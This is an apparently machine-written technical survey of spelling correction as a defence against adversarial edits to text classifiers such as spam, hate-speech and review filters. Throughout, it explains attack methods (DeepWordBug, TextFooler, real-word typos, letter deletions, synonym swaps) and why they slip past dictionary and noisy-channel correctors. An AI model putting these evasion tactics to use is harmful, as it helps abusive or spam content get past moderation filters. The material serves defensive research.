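# Context-sensitive spelling correction as a defence against word substitutions in adversarial text

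## Adversarial edits to text, and correction as a defence

Context-sensitive spelling correction fixes wrong words by using the words around them. An ordinary spell checker compares each word with a dictionary, so it flags "graffe" but passes "minuets" in "see you in five minuets". A context-sensitive corrector can flag "minuets" because "minutes" fits the phrase far better. *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (Kukich, 1992) traces work on automatic correction back to the 1960s. For most of the time since then, the errors came from typists and scanners. But some errors are deliberate. Spammers misspell words to get past filters while keeping the message readable, which *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes as a long-standing problem outside the laboratory.

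A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed list. Spam filters are one kind, and others sort film reviews into positive and negative, or mark posts as hate speech or rumour. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, write the classifier as a function F that takes a text x and returns a label, which is correct when F(x) = y, the true label. An attacker looks for a slightly changed text x′ that F labels differently. The attacker may want to get abusive posts past a hate speech filter, an example from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), or to smear a competitor's product with doctored reviews, an example from Wang and colleagues.

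An adversarial text is an input edited so that the classifier errs while a human reader would still give the original label. If someone rewrites "a wonderful film" as "a dreadful film" and the classifier's answer changes from positive to negative, the new answer is correct, so the edited text is not adversarial. Checking whether a human would keep the original label is expensive because people have to read the texts, so researchers often rely on proxies such as a limit on the number of changes or a computed score of similarity in meaning. These proxies can fail, so a reader might not agree that the original label still applies to some texts that an experiment counts as attacks.

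### Letter edits, word substitutions and the dictionary

A character-level edit inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces letters inside a word. A word substitution replaces the whole word with another correctly spelled one, often a synonym. Attackers can also add or paraphrase whole sentences, which a spelling corrector mostly can't undo. The labels vary a little between authors. Wang and colleagues count typos as word-level changes, but here a typo is always a character-level edit.

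Spelling research classifies errors by their result. In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) distinguish non-word errors, which produce a string that no dictionary contains, from real-word errors, which produce a valid word. Their example of a real-word error is "there" typed for "three", which comes from accidentally swapping two letters rather than deliberately substituting a word.

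Character-level edits can also produce real words. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the edits with a one-line film review, "Old-form moviemaking at its best." Inserting a letter turns "best" into "beast", and swapping its last two letters gives "bets", both of which are in any English dictionary. Replacing the whole word gives "way" or, with a word picked at random, "aggrandize". The table sets these beside two misspellings from Pruthi and colleagues. Its last column gives the edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one word into the other, with a swap of neighbouring letters counted as one change.

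| Original | Edited word | Edit | Kind of error | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | beuatiful | letters swapped | non-word | 1 |
| downbeat | dwnbeat | letter deleted | non-word | 1 |
| best | beast | letter inserted | real-word | 1 |
| best | bets | letters swapped | real-word | 1 |
| best | way | word substituted | real-word | 4 |
| best | aggrandize | word substituted | real-word | 10 |

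No row pairs a word substitution with a non-word error, because a substitution by definition puts a correctly spelled word in place.

Recent papers tend to treat the two divisions as one. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting attacks, leaves character-level edits out of its tests because spell checkers often filter them easily, and treats word substitution as the main practical threat. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) describes spelling and grammar checkers as robust against character-level attacks and ineffective against word-level ones. This is a fair rule of thumb, but it fails for "beast" and "bets", which are letter edits that a dictionary lookup accepts. How often that happens depends on the rules of the attack. Pruthi and colleagues let their attacker change only the internal letters of words with at least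 four letters, because people read such words without much trouble as long as the first and last letters stay the same. That rule forbids "bets" but allows "beast" and "bet".

Many classifiers use a fixed vocabulary and treat every string outside it as the same unknown word. If the classification of a review depended mainly on the word "beautiful", changing it to "beuatiful" removes that evidence. An edit that produces another vocabulary word, such as changing "best" to "beast" or "bet", gives the classifier evidence for the wrong word instead. Classifiers that read single letters or fragments of words avoid the unknown-word problem, but each misspelling gives them a different input, so the attacker has more variants to try.

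The source of an attack's replacement words largely determines what evidence a defence can use. Zhou and colleagues drew some replacements at random from the vocabulary, which produced "aggrandize". They chose others using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. This attack picked one of the original word's ten nearest neighbours, and so changed "best" to "way". The attacks that *RTD-Guard* uses choose replacements more carefully. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the classifier and replaces them with selected synonyms. PWWS also uses synonyms, and weighs each word's importance together with the effect of the swap. BAE takes replacements that fit the context from a masked language model, a neural network trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with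 stricter requirements on fluency and grammar.

In the film review example, "Old-form moviemaking at its aggrandize" is not a sentence, and "at its way" is hardly better. A corrector could flag both without any information about adversarial attacks. A reader shown only the edited sentence would probably not call the review positive either, because the word that made it positive is gone. Zhou and colleagues formally define an attack as a small change that alters the prediction, with no condition about a human reader. Their examples therefore illustrate the kinds of edit well, but they are easy cases for a defence that looks for odd words. Such a defence would have much less to detect in a grammatical adversarial text, where no word looks out of place.

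### The correction pipeline

A defence by correction edits the incoming text before passing it to the classifier, which is unchanged. It looks for suspicious words, assembles a candidate set of possible replacements for each, ranks the candidates and substitutes the best one. Kukich insisted on keeping detection and correction apart, since finding a string that is missing from a word list is much easier than working out which word belongs there. Detecting real-word errors is hard too because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, any word in the text could be the wrong one.

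In the film review, a detector that uses context flags "bets" because "at its bets" is an unlikely phrase. A traditional corrector then collects the dictionary words within a small edit distance, including "best", "bet", "bits", "pets" and, if the dictionary contains it, "bets" itself. Ranking these candidates by how well they fit after "moviemaking at its" puts "best" first. The classifier then receives the original sentence and labels it positive.

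The same procedure fails on "way" at a different step. A good detector may well flag the word, but the candidates one letter away are words like "say", "day" and "war", and the right word, "best", is four changes away. Ranking can't choose a word that isn't in the candidate set. A corrector meant for word substitutions has to find its candidates differently, for example by hiding the suspicious word and predicting a replacement from the context alone, which is roughly what Zhou and colleagues' system, DISP, does. Other designs merge the steps, such as Pruthi and colleagues' corrector, which predicts every word of the sentence again without a separate search for suspicious words.

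The defender's task is easier than a copy editor's, because the replacement need not be the original word. Zhou and colleagues assume that a word of similar meaning is enough for the classifier to label the text correctly. This is reasonable for a film review, where "at its finest" would serve as well as "at its best".

Much of a corrector's appeal is practical, because a developer can add one without retraining the classifier. The usual alternative, adversarial training, involves adding attacked texts to the training data and training the classifier again, which is slow and expensive for a large model. Pruthi and colleagues add that a separately trained corrector can serve several classifiers and learn from large collections of unlabelled text. An organisation that rents its classifier from another company and cannot retrain it can still put a corrector in front of it.

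Cleaning text before processing it is also an old practice. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) call such systems "double-step" methods and report that industry customarily uses them, but they are less enthusiastic about them as research. Correction discards information. Someone who types "allñow" for "allow" probably has a Spanish keyboard, which is useful evidence when the task is to identify the writer. There is also no agreed standard of correct text, as "labor" and "labour" show. For a defence, the more pressing difficulty is that the classifier treats the corrected text as clean and cannot recover the earlier word when the corrector makes a mistake.

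Mistakes of this kind are common in everyday software. According to a University of Toronto research page, autocorrect sometimes silently changes a non-word into the wrong real word, which a dictionary can no longer detect as an error. Jurafsky and Martin warn of overcorrection, in which a corrector replaces a rare but correct word, often a name, with a more frequent one. A defence that runs on every incoming text will run mostly on texts that nobody has attacked, so it has many chances to introduce such errors.

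### How to score a defence

Four figures measure how the attack and the corrector affect the classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attacker then makes it mislabel 600 of those 900. The attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled texts for which the attack produces a wrong label, is 600 out of 900, or 67%. After-attack accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the attacked inputs with no defence, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. If a corrector processes the attacked reviews and the classifier then labels 700 of them correctly, the restored accuracy is 70%. The fourth figure is the accuracy on unattacked reviews with the corrector in place. If it falls from 90% to 85%, the corrector has made the classifier less accurate for ordinary users.

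Restored accuracy means little without the after-attack accuracy. A restored accuracy of 70% is a gain of 40 points if the attack had lowered accuracy to 30%, but only 2 points if it had lowered it to 68%. Restored accuracy also measures whether the classifier's labels are correct, not whether the original words were recovered, so a corrector can score well while leaving the text garbled.

Detection needs its own measures. *Spellchecking by computer* notes that a checker can fail in two ways, by flagging a correct word or by letting an error through. Precision is the share of flagged words that really were edited, and recall is the share of edited words that the detector flags. If a 200-word review has one edited word and a detector flags five words, including the edited one, recall is 100% and precision is 20%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),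 which gives 33% here. It stays low unless both are high.

Some detectors classify a whole text as attacked or not, without changing its words. Precision and recall are then calculated over texts, and the false positive rate, the share of unattacked texts that the detector flags, also becomes important. Precision depends heavily on the proportion of texts that are attacked. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of about 95% when half the texts are attacked, but below 2% when only one in a thousand is. Experiments often use a roughly even split, while the proportion in a real stream of messages may be much closer to one in a thousand.

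### Attacks that take the defence into account

All these figures depend on which attacked texts the experimenter uses. The simplest procedure is to attack the undefended classifier, save the texts that fool it, and run them through the corrector. An adaptive attack targets the classifier and its defence together. The attacker edits the text, runs it through the corrector and then the classifier, and keeps trying edits until the final label is wrong.

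Pruthi and colleagues give a definition of robustness that makes the difference precise. Let A(s) be the set of all edited versions of a text s that the rules allow, and let C be the classifier. The text scores 1 if C gives the true label y to every version in A(s), and 0 if even one version fools it; robustness is the average score over all texts:

R = average over s of ( min over s′ in A(s) of 1(C(s′) = y) )

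Here 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. With a corrector W in front of C, an adaptive attack searches A(s) for the minimum of 1(C(W(s′)) = y). A test on saved texts uses one version s\* from A(s) that fools C without the corrector, and records only whether C(W(s\*)) = y. The minimum over A(s) cannot be higher than the score on s\*, so a complete adaptive search over the same permitted edits can only lower the defence's score or leave it unchanged.

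An attack aimed at the corrector can lower the score in ways that tests on saved texts don't show. The attacker might choose an edit that doesn't harm the undefended classifier but misleads the corrector. For example, if someone types "bst" and the corrector changes it to "bust", the correction introduces the damaging word.

Zhou and colleagues produced 50 edited versions of each test text and kept one that changed the prediction or, if none did, the one with the lowest confidence. Their account of this search does not mention the defence, so their test probably used texts made to fool the classifier alone. Pruthi and colleagues appear to have attacked the corrector and the classifier together, since they treat the two as one composed model. They also argue that a good corrector should leave the attacker few distinct outputs to choose from, which would matter little if the attacker could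 not probe the corrector. Their search is not exhaustive beyond one edit. For two-letter attacks, it fixes the most promising first edit and then looks for a second, so they describe the score as an upper bound on the true robustness.

An attacker can adapt to the defence without inside knowledge of it, because anyone who can send texts to a live system and observe the labels is testing the whole pipeline, including the corrector. A spammer with a free e-mail account can do this, so the adaptive test is the more realistic of the two for any filter that the public can query.

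## Dictionary spell checkers and why correctly spelled words pass them

A dictionary spell checker detects errors by flagging every word of a text that is missing from its dictionary. Mitton's *Spellcheckers* uses "dictionary" to mean a list of correct spellings. Such a list has no definitions or grammar, so looking up a string can show only whether it is a word. The checker applies its later steps only to the strings it flags.

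### Looking up each word

The Unix program spell, which Kukich treats as typical of early work on error detection, compared every string in a document with a list of 25,000 words tailored to technical writing. It returned the strings it could not find and left the corrections to the user. Such programs usually speed up the lookup with a hash table, which lets them calculate a storage address from a word's letters and go straight to that address instead of comparing the word with every entry.

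Early computers had little memory, and some of the tricks that saved space also let misspellings through. Some programs computed an address from each word and stored only a mark showing that the address was in use, so a misspelling that produced the same address passed as a word. Others stored only the stems of words and stripped off endings before the lookup, which could make "adviseed" acceptable. Larger memories have made both tricks less necessary, but dictionary checkers still accept a listed word wherever it appears.

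Checkers that use no dictionary also tend to miss correctly spelled substitutions. Kukich and Mitton both describe a system from 1975 that counted the three-letter sequences in a document and ranked the words by how peculiar their sequences were. The typo "exmination" stands out because few words contain "exm" or "xmi". In one 108-page document, 23 of the 30 misspelled words were among the 100 most peculiar. But this system also scores a word by its letters alone, and a correctly spelled synonym usually consists of ordinary letter sequences.

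### Finding and ranking candidates

After flagging a word, a checker must find possible replacements. Damerau (1964), in *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors*, assumed that a word missing from the dictionary contains at most one error: a wrong letter, a missing letter, an extra letter or a swap of two neighbouring letters. His program tested whether undoing one such error would produce a dictionary word. On garbled text, it identified the right word for over 95% of such errors.

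Mitton works through a version of this method with the misspelling "pord". The program removes each letter in turn, swaps each neighbouring pair, replaces each letter with every other letter of the alphabet, and inserts every letter at every position. For a word of n letters, that makes n deletions, n − 1 swaps, 25n replacements and 26(n + 1) insertions, or 53n + 25 strings in all, counting a few repeats. "Pord" produces 237 strings, and Mitton finds twelve words among them, including "pod", "cord", "word" and "port". They do not include "poured", the word needed in "Mother pord the tea", because it is two insertions away.

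Longer words are easier to correct. The same procedure produces 502 strings for "beuatiful", and "beautiful" is the only English word among them, so a dictionary corrector can undo that attack without looking at the rest of the sentence.

The usual limit of one or two edits rests on evidence about how people misspell. Kukich reports Damerau's finding that about 80% of misspelled words contained a single error. Later counts vary with the kind of text. In a group of databases, 6% of 50,000 misspellings contained more than one error, compared with 31% in a collection of handwritten essays. A low limit is therefore reasonable for typists' mistakes, but much less so for attackers' edits, because attackers choose them for their effect on a classifier.

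The simplest ranking puts the candidates with the smallest edit distance first. Mitton's example is "yot", which is one edit from "pot", two from "yoke" and three from "yacht", so "yacht" comes last even though it is probably what the writer meant. A more elaborate checker assigns a penalty to each change, with smaller penalties for common mistakes. In Mitton's illustration, typing "y" for "p" has a penalty of 5, while leaving out the silent "ch" of "yacht" has a penalty of only 2. "Yacht" then ranks first with a total of 3, ahead of "pot" at 5 and "yoke" at 7.

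Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990) replaced such hand-picked costs with probabilities. For a typo t, their program chooses the candidate c that maximises

Pr(c) × Pr(t | c)

where Pr(c) is the probability of the word and Pr(t | c) is the probability that someone who meant to type c would type t. Given "acress", the program can weigh "actress", which a typist would have had to type without its "t", against "across", which would need an "e" in place of the "o". This is a better way of ordering candidates than counting edits, because it takes account of both common words and common slips. But the program works only on words that Unix spell has already rejected. However good its probabilities are, it never applies them to a word in the dictionary.

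### What happens to a substituted word

In the film review where "way" replaced "best", the checker finds "way" in its dictionary and accepts it. It generates no candidate corrections, so how well it ranks them makes no difference.

If a person notices the odd word and asks the checker for alternatives to "way", it will not suggest "best", which is four edits away and beyond the usual limit. Raising the limit to four would admit "best", but similarity in spelling would then hardly narrow the choice, because every English word of four letters or fewer is within four edits of "way".

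A defence has to solve both of these separate failures. They come from a design based on the assumption that a wrong word will look like the right one. Typing slips usually produce such words, but synonyms usually have little spelling in common.

Wang and colleagues give an example of a word substitution in which even a careful reader would find nothing to correct. The classifier under attack performs natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a runner in purple who "strives for the finish line", and the second reads "A runner wants to head for the finish line." The classifier labelled the second as following from the first, with 86% confidence. After the attacker changed "runner" to "racer" in the second sentence, the classifier labelled the two as contradictory, with 43% confidence.

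"Racer" is a common word and the edited sentence is ordinary English. The words closest to it in spelling include "races", "raced" and "pacer", while "runner" is three edits away. Wang and colleagues used the case to question the neural word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues, which reads the surrounding words. A dictionary checker is even less likely to correct the substitution, since it considers only the letters of "racer".

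Other examples in the same survey are much clumsier, and a dictionary checker misses them too. One attack changes "plotless comedy" to "plotless funny" and "the laughs are few and far between" to "the laughs are little and far between". Many readers would notice something wrong with both phrases, and a grammar checker might too. But "funny" and "little" are in every English dictionary, and they are five and six edits from the words they replaced. A dictionary checker's failure on a set of word substitutions therefore does not show how natural the attacked texts are.

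Wang and colleagues conclude that spelling checks work against character-level edits, are "partly useful" against word-level attacks, and have low prospects overall as a defence. The partial success may partly reflect their broader use of "word-level", which includes misspellings that a dictionary catches. A plain dictionary lookup does not detect substitutions by correctly spelled words.

### Why a larger dictionary hides more errors

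Adding words to a dictionary reduces false alarms over names and technical terms, but it also makes a misspelling more likely to match a listed word. Mitton's example is "the teacher tort us". A checker whose dictionary contains the legal term "tort" accepts the sentence, while one with a smaller dictionary that omits the word would flag the error.

In *A note on undetected typing errors*, Peterson (1986) concluded that spelling programs should use small word lists suited to the topic of the text. Kukich reports that Peterson based this advice on calculations that made every possible single error in each word on a list of 350,000. About half a percent of the results were other words on the list. This figure may be misleadingly low because it gives long, rare words the same weight as short, common ones.

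Short words are far more likely to turn into one another. Of the 237 strings that a single edit can make from "best", at least 19 are English words, among them "rest", "test", "west", "bust", "beat", "belt", "beast", "bet" and "bets". That is 8%, or 16 times Peterson's average. Since short words also make up much of ordinary writing, he recalculated the share of undetected errors with each word weighted by its frequency. The estimates then rose steeply with the size of the dictionary:

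| Dictionary | Estimated share of typing errors that produce another listed word |
|---|---|
| small | 2% |
| 50,000 words | 10% |
| 350,000 words | almost 16% |

With the largest list, nearly one typing error in six would pass the lookup. The share can be higher in real writing, because people also confuse words such as "there" and "their", and an estimate based on single-letter slips mostly leaves out these confusions. Mitton cites several analyses of handwritten text in which real-word errors made up between a quarter and a third of all misspelled words.

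Damerau and Mays (1989) challenged Peterson's advice with a test, described by Kukich, on more than 22 million words of text. Enlarging a list of the most frequent words from 50,000 to 60,000 removed 1,348 false alarms and let through only 23 more errors. When people write a rare word, they usually mean it. This is a strong argument for using the larger dictionary in an office spell checker, and Mitton accepts it with one exception. Some rare words closely resemble common ones and are more often mistakes than not. "Calender", a machine for smoothing cloth or paper, occurs 14 times in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and all 14 are misspellings of "calendar".

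Neither side of this argument had attackers in mind. Peterson's percentages describe random errors, but an attacker can look for edits that produce valid words and use only those. If an attack allows any single-letter change, "best" has at least 19 undetectable edits, and the attacker needs only one that misleads the classifier. No single edit turns "beautiful" into another English word. Damerau and Mays's result likewise depends on writers choosing rare words because they mean them, whereas an attacker may choose a word because it was rare in the classifier's training data.

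A smaller dictionary would help little against word substitutions. A short list might omit "aggrandize", so the checker would flag "moviemaking at its aggrandize", but "best" would still not be among the candidate corrections. No usable list could omit "way" or "funny", because the checker would then flag every legitimate use of these very common words.

### How much an autocorrector recovers from letter edits

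A dictionary corrector can restore much of the accuracy that a classifier loses to misspellings. An early test appears in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that changes letters in selected words. In one example, changing "heart" to "herat" in the phrase "a special place in my heart" switches the classifier's label for a film review from positive to negative.

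Gao and colleagues tested spelling correction as a defence by putting a freely available Python autocorrector in front of a neural classifier that sorts texts into four classes. The classifier labelled 88.5% of the original texts correctly. The table gives its accuracy on the attacked texts without the autocorrector and then with it.

| Edit made to each selected word | After-attack accuracy | Restored accuracy |
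|---|---|---|
| one letter inserted | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| two neighbouring letters swapped | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| one letter replaced | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| one letter deleted | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| two letters replaced | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| two letters deleted | 14.3% | 33.7% |

All six attacks did about the same damage to the undefended classifier, so the differences in the last column are easy to interpret. The autocorrector recovered more than nine-tenths of the lost accuracy after insertions, but about a quarter after two deletions. The resulting 33.7% is not far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four equally common classes.

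Deletions are probably harder to repair because they leave less of the original word. A shorter string is close to more dictionary words, so the corrector has more wrong candidates to choose from. The string is also more likely to be a valid word already, in which case the corrector leaves it unchanged. Two edits make repair harder still because the original word is then further away and other words may be closer.

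This test used texts made to fool the classifier without its autocorrector. Even so, an attacker could defeat most of the defence by deleting two letters instead of inserting one. Gao and colleagues also object that an autocorrector adds a great deal of computation and erases deliberate misspellings that might themselves be evidence of a malicious message.

### Using context to choose among repairs

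The Python autocorrector's weak results on heavier edits suggest using the rest of the sentence to choose between candidate corrections. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, built such a system for abusive comments and spam. Their example is "stupd", which is one edit from both "stupid" and "stud", so edit distance cannot decide between them. The neighbouring words usually show which one was meant.

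Their system first checks each word against a vocabulary. For the comments and the spam, the vocabulary consists of words that occur more than 100 times in a collection of English Wikipedia text. This threshold excludes many of the rare words that worried Peterson. If a word is missing, the system collects the vocabulary words at the smallest edit distance from it, then uses word embeddings to compare these candidates with the context.

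In this scheme, each word is a vector v. For a window of p words on either side of the misspelling, the system looks for the mixture of context vectors that comes nearest to the candidate's own vector:

dist(c, p) = min over a of ‖ Σ aᵢvᵢ − v_c ‖² ÷ ‖v_c‖

Here v_c is the candidate's vector, the vᵢ are the vectors of the context words, and the aᵢ are weights the system can set freely. A small distance means the candidate fits well. The system repeats the calculation for windows of one, two, three and four words, multiplies each distance by 1/p, and adds up the results. The nearest words count the most because they belong to every window and the smallest window has the largest weight. In "the stu\*pid and stubborn administrators", "stubborn" is a better clue to the damaged word than "administrators".

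To test their system, Gong and colleagues made up to two random letter edits in the words that mattered most to a toxicity scorer or a spam filter. The edits reduced the spam filter's accuracy from 98% to 72%. In the toxic comments, their system restored the correct word in 84.0% of cases, compared with 71.3% for Ekphrasis (a tool made for social media text), 47.6% for the spelling library PyEnchant, and 32.3% for a checker based on Google's search engine. On the spam e-mails, their system scored 78.6% and the best of the other three scored 63.9%.

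In one example from Gong and colleagues, the attacked phrase is "anti American ahte groups", where "ahte" is one edit from both "hate" and "ate". Ekphrasis changed it to "ate", a new real-word error that a second dictionary check would have missed. Gong and colleagues' system used the context to correct it to "hate". But if the attacker had typed "ate" in the first place, their system would have found the word in its vocabulary and would not have compared it with the context.

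### Alshemali and Kalita's defence

Alshemali and Kalita (2019), in *Toward Mitigating Adversarial Texts*, combined word frequency with two kinds of context in a defence for text classifiers. Their corrector also begins with a dictionary test. When a word fails the test, the corrector collects the dictionary words within two edits of it and gives each candidate c the score

score(c) = frequency(c) + bigram(previous word, c) + bigram(c, next word) + similarity(c, context)

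A bigram is a pair of neighbouring words. One bigram term measures how common the candidate is after the previous word, and the other measures how common it is before the next word. The last term is the cosine similarity between the candidate and the four words on each side. Cosine similarity measures how closely two word vectors point in the same direction, and is high for words that occur in similar contexts. The candidate with the highest total replaces the misspelling.

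In the invented sentence "the film is at its bst when nobody speaks at all", "bst" is not in the dictionary, so the corrector looks for candidates. The table ranks four of them using invented scores from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Edits from "bst" | Frequency | After "its" | Before "when" | Similarity to context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2.15 |
| but | 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.32 |
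| beast | 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| bust | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Frequency alone would choose "but", the most common of the four words, and edit distance alone would leave a three-way tie. The bigrams make "best" the top choice, because "its best" is a common phrase and "its but" is not. This improves on the autocorrector in the DeepWordBug test if the correct word is within two edits and the spelling being checked is not in the dictionary.

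If the attacker writes "bets" instead of "bst", the same score would very probably still rank "best" first, but the corrector never calculates it because "bets" is in the dictionary. The bigram table already contains the information needed to treat "bets" as a possible error. However, the program uses that table only to rank repairs for words that fail the dictionary test. If the attacker writes "way", the corrector fails at both steps described earlier, because "way" is also in the dictionary and "best" is more than two edits away.

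Alshemali and Kalita tested the defence on two collections of reviews from Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses. The classifier labels each review in Yelp Polarity as positive or negative, and predicts one of five star ratings for each review in Yelp Full. They took the first 1,280 reviews from each collection and applied six published attacks, all of which produce misspellings. The average accuracies over the six attacks were as follows.

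| Data | After-attack accuracy | Restored accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp Polarity | 62.1% | 88.7% | 26.6 |
| Yelp Full | 40.2% | 56.5% | 16.3 |

These are substantial gains, though the attacks were fairly mild on average. They left a two-way review classifier with 62.1% accuracy, which is better than chance, whereas DeepWordBug cut a four-way classifier's accuracy to between 12% and 15%. Because the data and classifiers differ, these figures cannot show which defence is better. An average over six attacks can also hide a poor result on one of them, as the spread in the DeepWordBug test shows.

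Alshemali and Kalita also compared their corrector with six publicly available spelling tools, measuring correction accuracy, the share of misspelled words that a tool turned back into the original. On the two hardest attacks, their corrector restored about 52% of the words and Google's checker about 26%. They report a margin of at least 25.56 points over all six tools, so Google's checker was apparently the strongest competitor. In the test by Gong and colleagues, a checker based on Google's search engine came last. The ranking of off-the-shelf tools evidently depends a good deal on which errors the experimenter introduces, so a single comparison is weak evidence that one tool is better in general.

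A correction accuracy of 52% also means that nearly half the misspelled words in those two attacks stayed wrong. A classifier can still predict the right label if the repaired and untouched words provide enough evidence for it. But some failed corrections leave a plausible wrong word in the text, which may lead to the wrong label.

The defence barely reduced accuracy on clean text, largely because the corrector changes only words that are missing from its dictionary. Most words in an unattacked review are spelled correctly, so only names, slang, new words and typos are at risk of being changed. For the same reason, the corrector cannot change a correctly spelled word that an attacker has substituted.

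The experiment could not reveal that weakness, because none of the six attacks was designed to replace words with other correctly spelled ones. Alshemali and Kalita present the system as a defence against non-word misspellings and leave real-word errors to future work. A better score alone would not extend the system to real-word errors, because the corrector would have to compare every word in the text, including the great majority that are correct, with its possible replacements. It would also need a threshold for how much better an alternative must fit before it replaces a word the writer may have intended.

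## Correctors built to find real-word errors

A corrector that checks correctly spelled words for errors needs a rule for when to replace them. Mays, Damerau and Mercer at IBM derived one from probabilities in 1991. Their rule easily catches "bets" typed for "best", but it misses almost any well-chosen synonym.

### The noisy-channel rule

The rule treats typing as a noisy channel, a line that sometimes garbles messages. Like the program of Kernighan and colleagues, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the typing slip. But it also applies this calculation to correctly spelled words, and it bases each candidate's probability on the surrounding sentence.

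To measure fit, Mays and colleagues used a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it, using counts from a large body of text. Changing the word wᵢ affects three of these estimates, so the fit of a candidate is

P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₂, wᵢ₋₁) × P(wᵢ₊₁ | wᵢ₋₁, wᵢ) × P(wᵢ₊₂ | wᵢ, wᵢ₊₁)

The model of typing is much cruder. As Jurafsky and Martin set it out, a writer types the intended word with probability a, and the model divides the remaining 1 − a equally among n spelling variants, usually the dictionary words one edit away. Keeping the typed word x therefore scores a × fit(x), while replacing it with a candidate c scores (1 − a)/n × fit(c). The replacement wins when

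fit(c) ÷ fit(x) > a·n ÷ (1 − a)

If a is 0.99 and n is 10, the right-hand side is 0.99 × 10 ÷ 0.01 = 990, so a candidate must fit the sentence 990 times better than the typed word. This threshold depends heavily on how careful the writer is assumed to be. With the same ten variants, it drops to 190 if a is 0.95 and rises to 9,990 if a is 0.999.

In the film review "Old-form moviemaking at its bets", the right word, "best", is far more likely than "bets". The table gives invented probabilities, in chances per million, for the word after "at its".

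| Word | Fit (per million) | Typing factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bets (as typed) | 2 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| best | 50,000 | 0.001 | 50 |
| bits | 4 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| pets | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

"Best" fits 25,000 times better than "bets", well above the threshold of 990 for ten neighbours. A large dictionary contains more than ten neighbours of "bets", including "jets", "lets", "nets" and "sets", but even 25 neighbours would raise the threshold to only 2,475.

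Jurafsky and Martin work through a similar case, "two of thew", using real counts. "Thew" is a rare word meaning muscular strength. After "two of", the probability of "the" is about 0.48 and the probability of "thew" is about one in ten million. Instead of treating all typing errors as equally likely, they estimate that people type "thew" for "the" seven times in a million. They set a, the probability that a word was typed correctly, at 0.95. "The" still scores 35 times higher than "thew". If that typing error were 40 times rarer, the program would keep "thew".

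### Why the rule misses synonyms

When an attacker replaces "best" with "way", the rule, like a dictionary corrector, fails because "best" is not among its candidates. If it were, the rule would probably correct this clumsy substitution, since "at its way" is nearly as odd as "at its bets".

A good synonym causes a second problem. If a defender adds synonyms to the candidates, "runner" becomes a possible correction for "racer" in "A racer wants to head for the finish line." Both words fit. If "runner" were five times more probable there, it would still fall far short of the required factor of 990. The added candidates also increase n, which raises the required factor. With ten spelling variants and 20 synonyms, it would be 2,970.

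Lowering a doesn't solve the problem. With ten candidates, a ratio of five is enough only if a·10 ÷ (1 − a) is less than 5, which requires a below one third. The corrector would have to assume that the writer got more than two words in three wrong, and it would then replace ordinary words throughout texts that nobody had attacked. A defender might reasonably lower a only for the words that matter most to the classifier, since attackers concentrate on those, but even a = 0.5 requires a ratio above 10. If the attacker's word is more common than the original, the ratio is below one and the attacker's version is more probable in context.

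### Finding the error is harder than fixing it

The original test of the trigram method gave little indication of how many correct words it would wrongly change. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2014) reports that Mays and colleagues took 100 newswire sentences containing only words from a 20,000-word vocabulary. They then added every sentence they could make by changing one word to another vocabulary word one edit away. The program scored a point only if it produced the original sentence. Since almost every sentence in the test set contained an error, a program that made many changes would usually be right to change something.

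Wilcox-O'Hearn, Hirst and Budanitsky re-evaluated the method in 2008 on more realistic test data, about 300,000 words from the *Wall Street Journal* with an artificial error in roughly one word in 200. Islam and Inkpen (2009) give the results, with some later corrections, in *Real-Word Spelling Correction using Google Web 1T n-gram Data Set*. The trigram method detected 762 of about 1,400 errors (54.4% recall) and restored the right word in 688 of those 762 cases, or about 90%. Its detection precision was 52.8%, so it also flagged about 680 correct words.

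Wilcox-O'Hearn's 2014 study tested the two steps separately on Wikipedia articles. In the first test, a trigram model compared pairs of sentences, each an original and a copy with random one-edit errors, and rated the original as more probable in 94.9% of cases. In the second, the full corrector examined every word, with all its one-edit variants as candidates, and allowed for more than one error per sentence. The table shows how well it detected errors at three settings of a, in text with one error in 200 words and in text with one in 20.

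| Setting of a | Precision, 1 in 200 | Recall, 1 in 200 | Precision, 1 in 20 | Recall, 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17.6% | 77.1% | 69.0% | 77.1% |
| 0.995 | 37.5% | 58.7% | 86.8% | 61.4% |
| 0.9995 | 61.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% | 42.3% |

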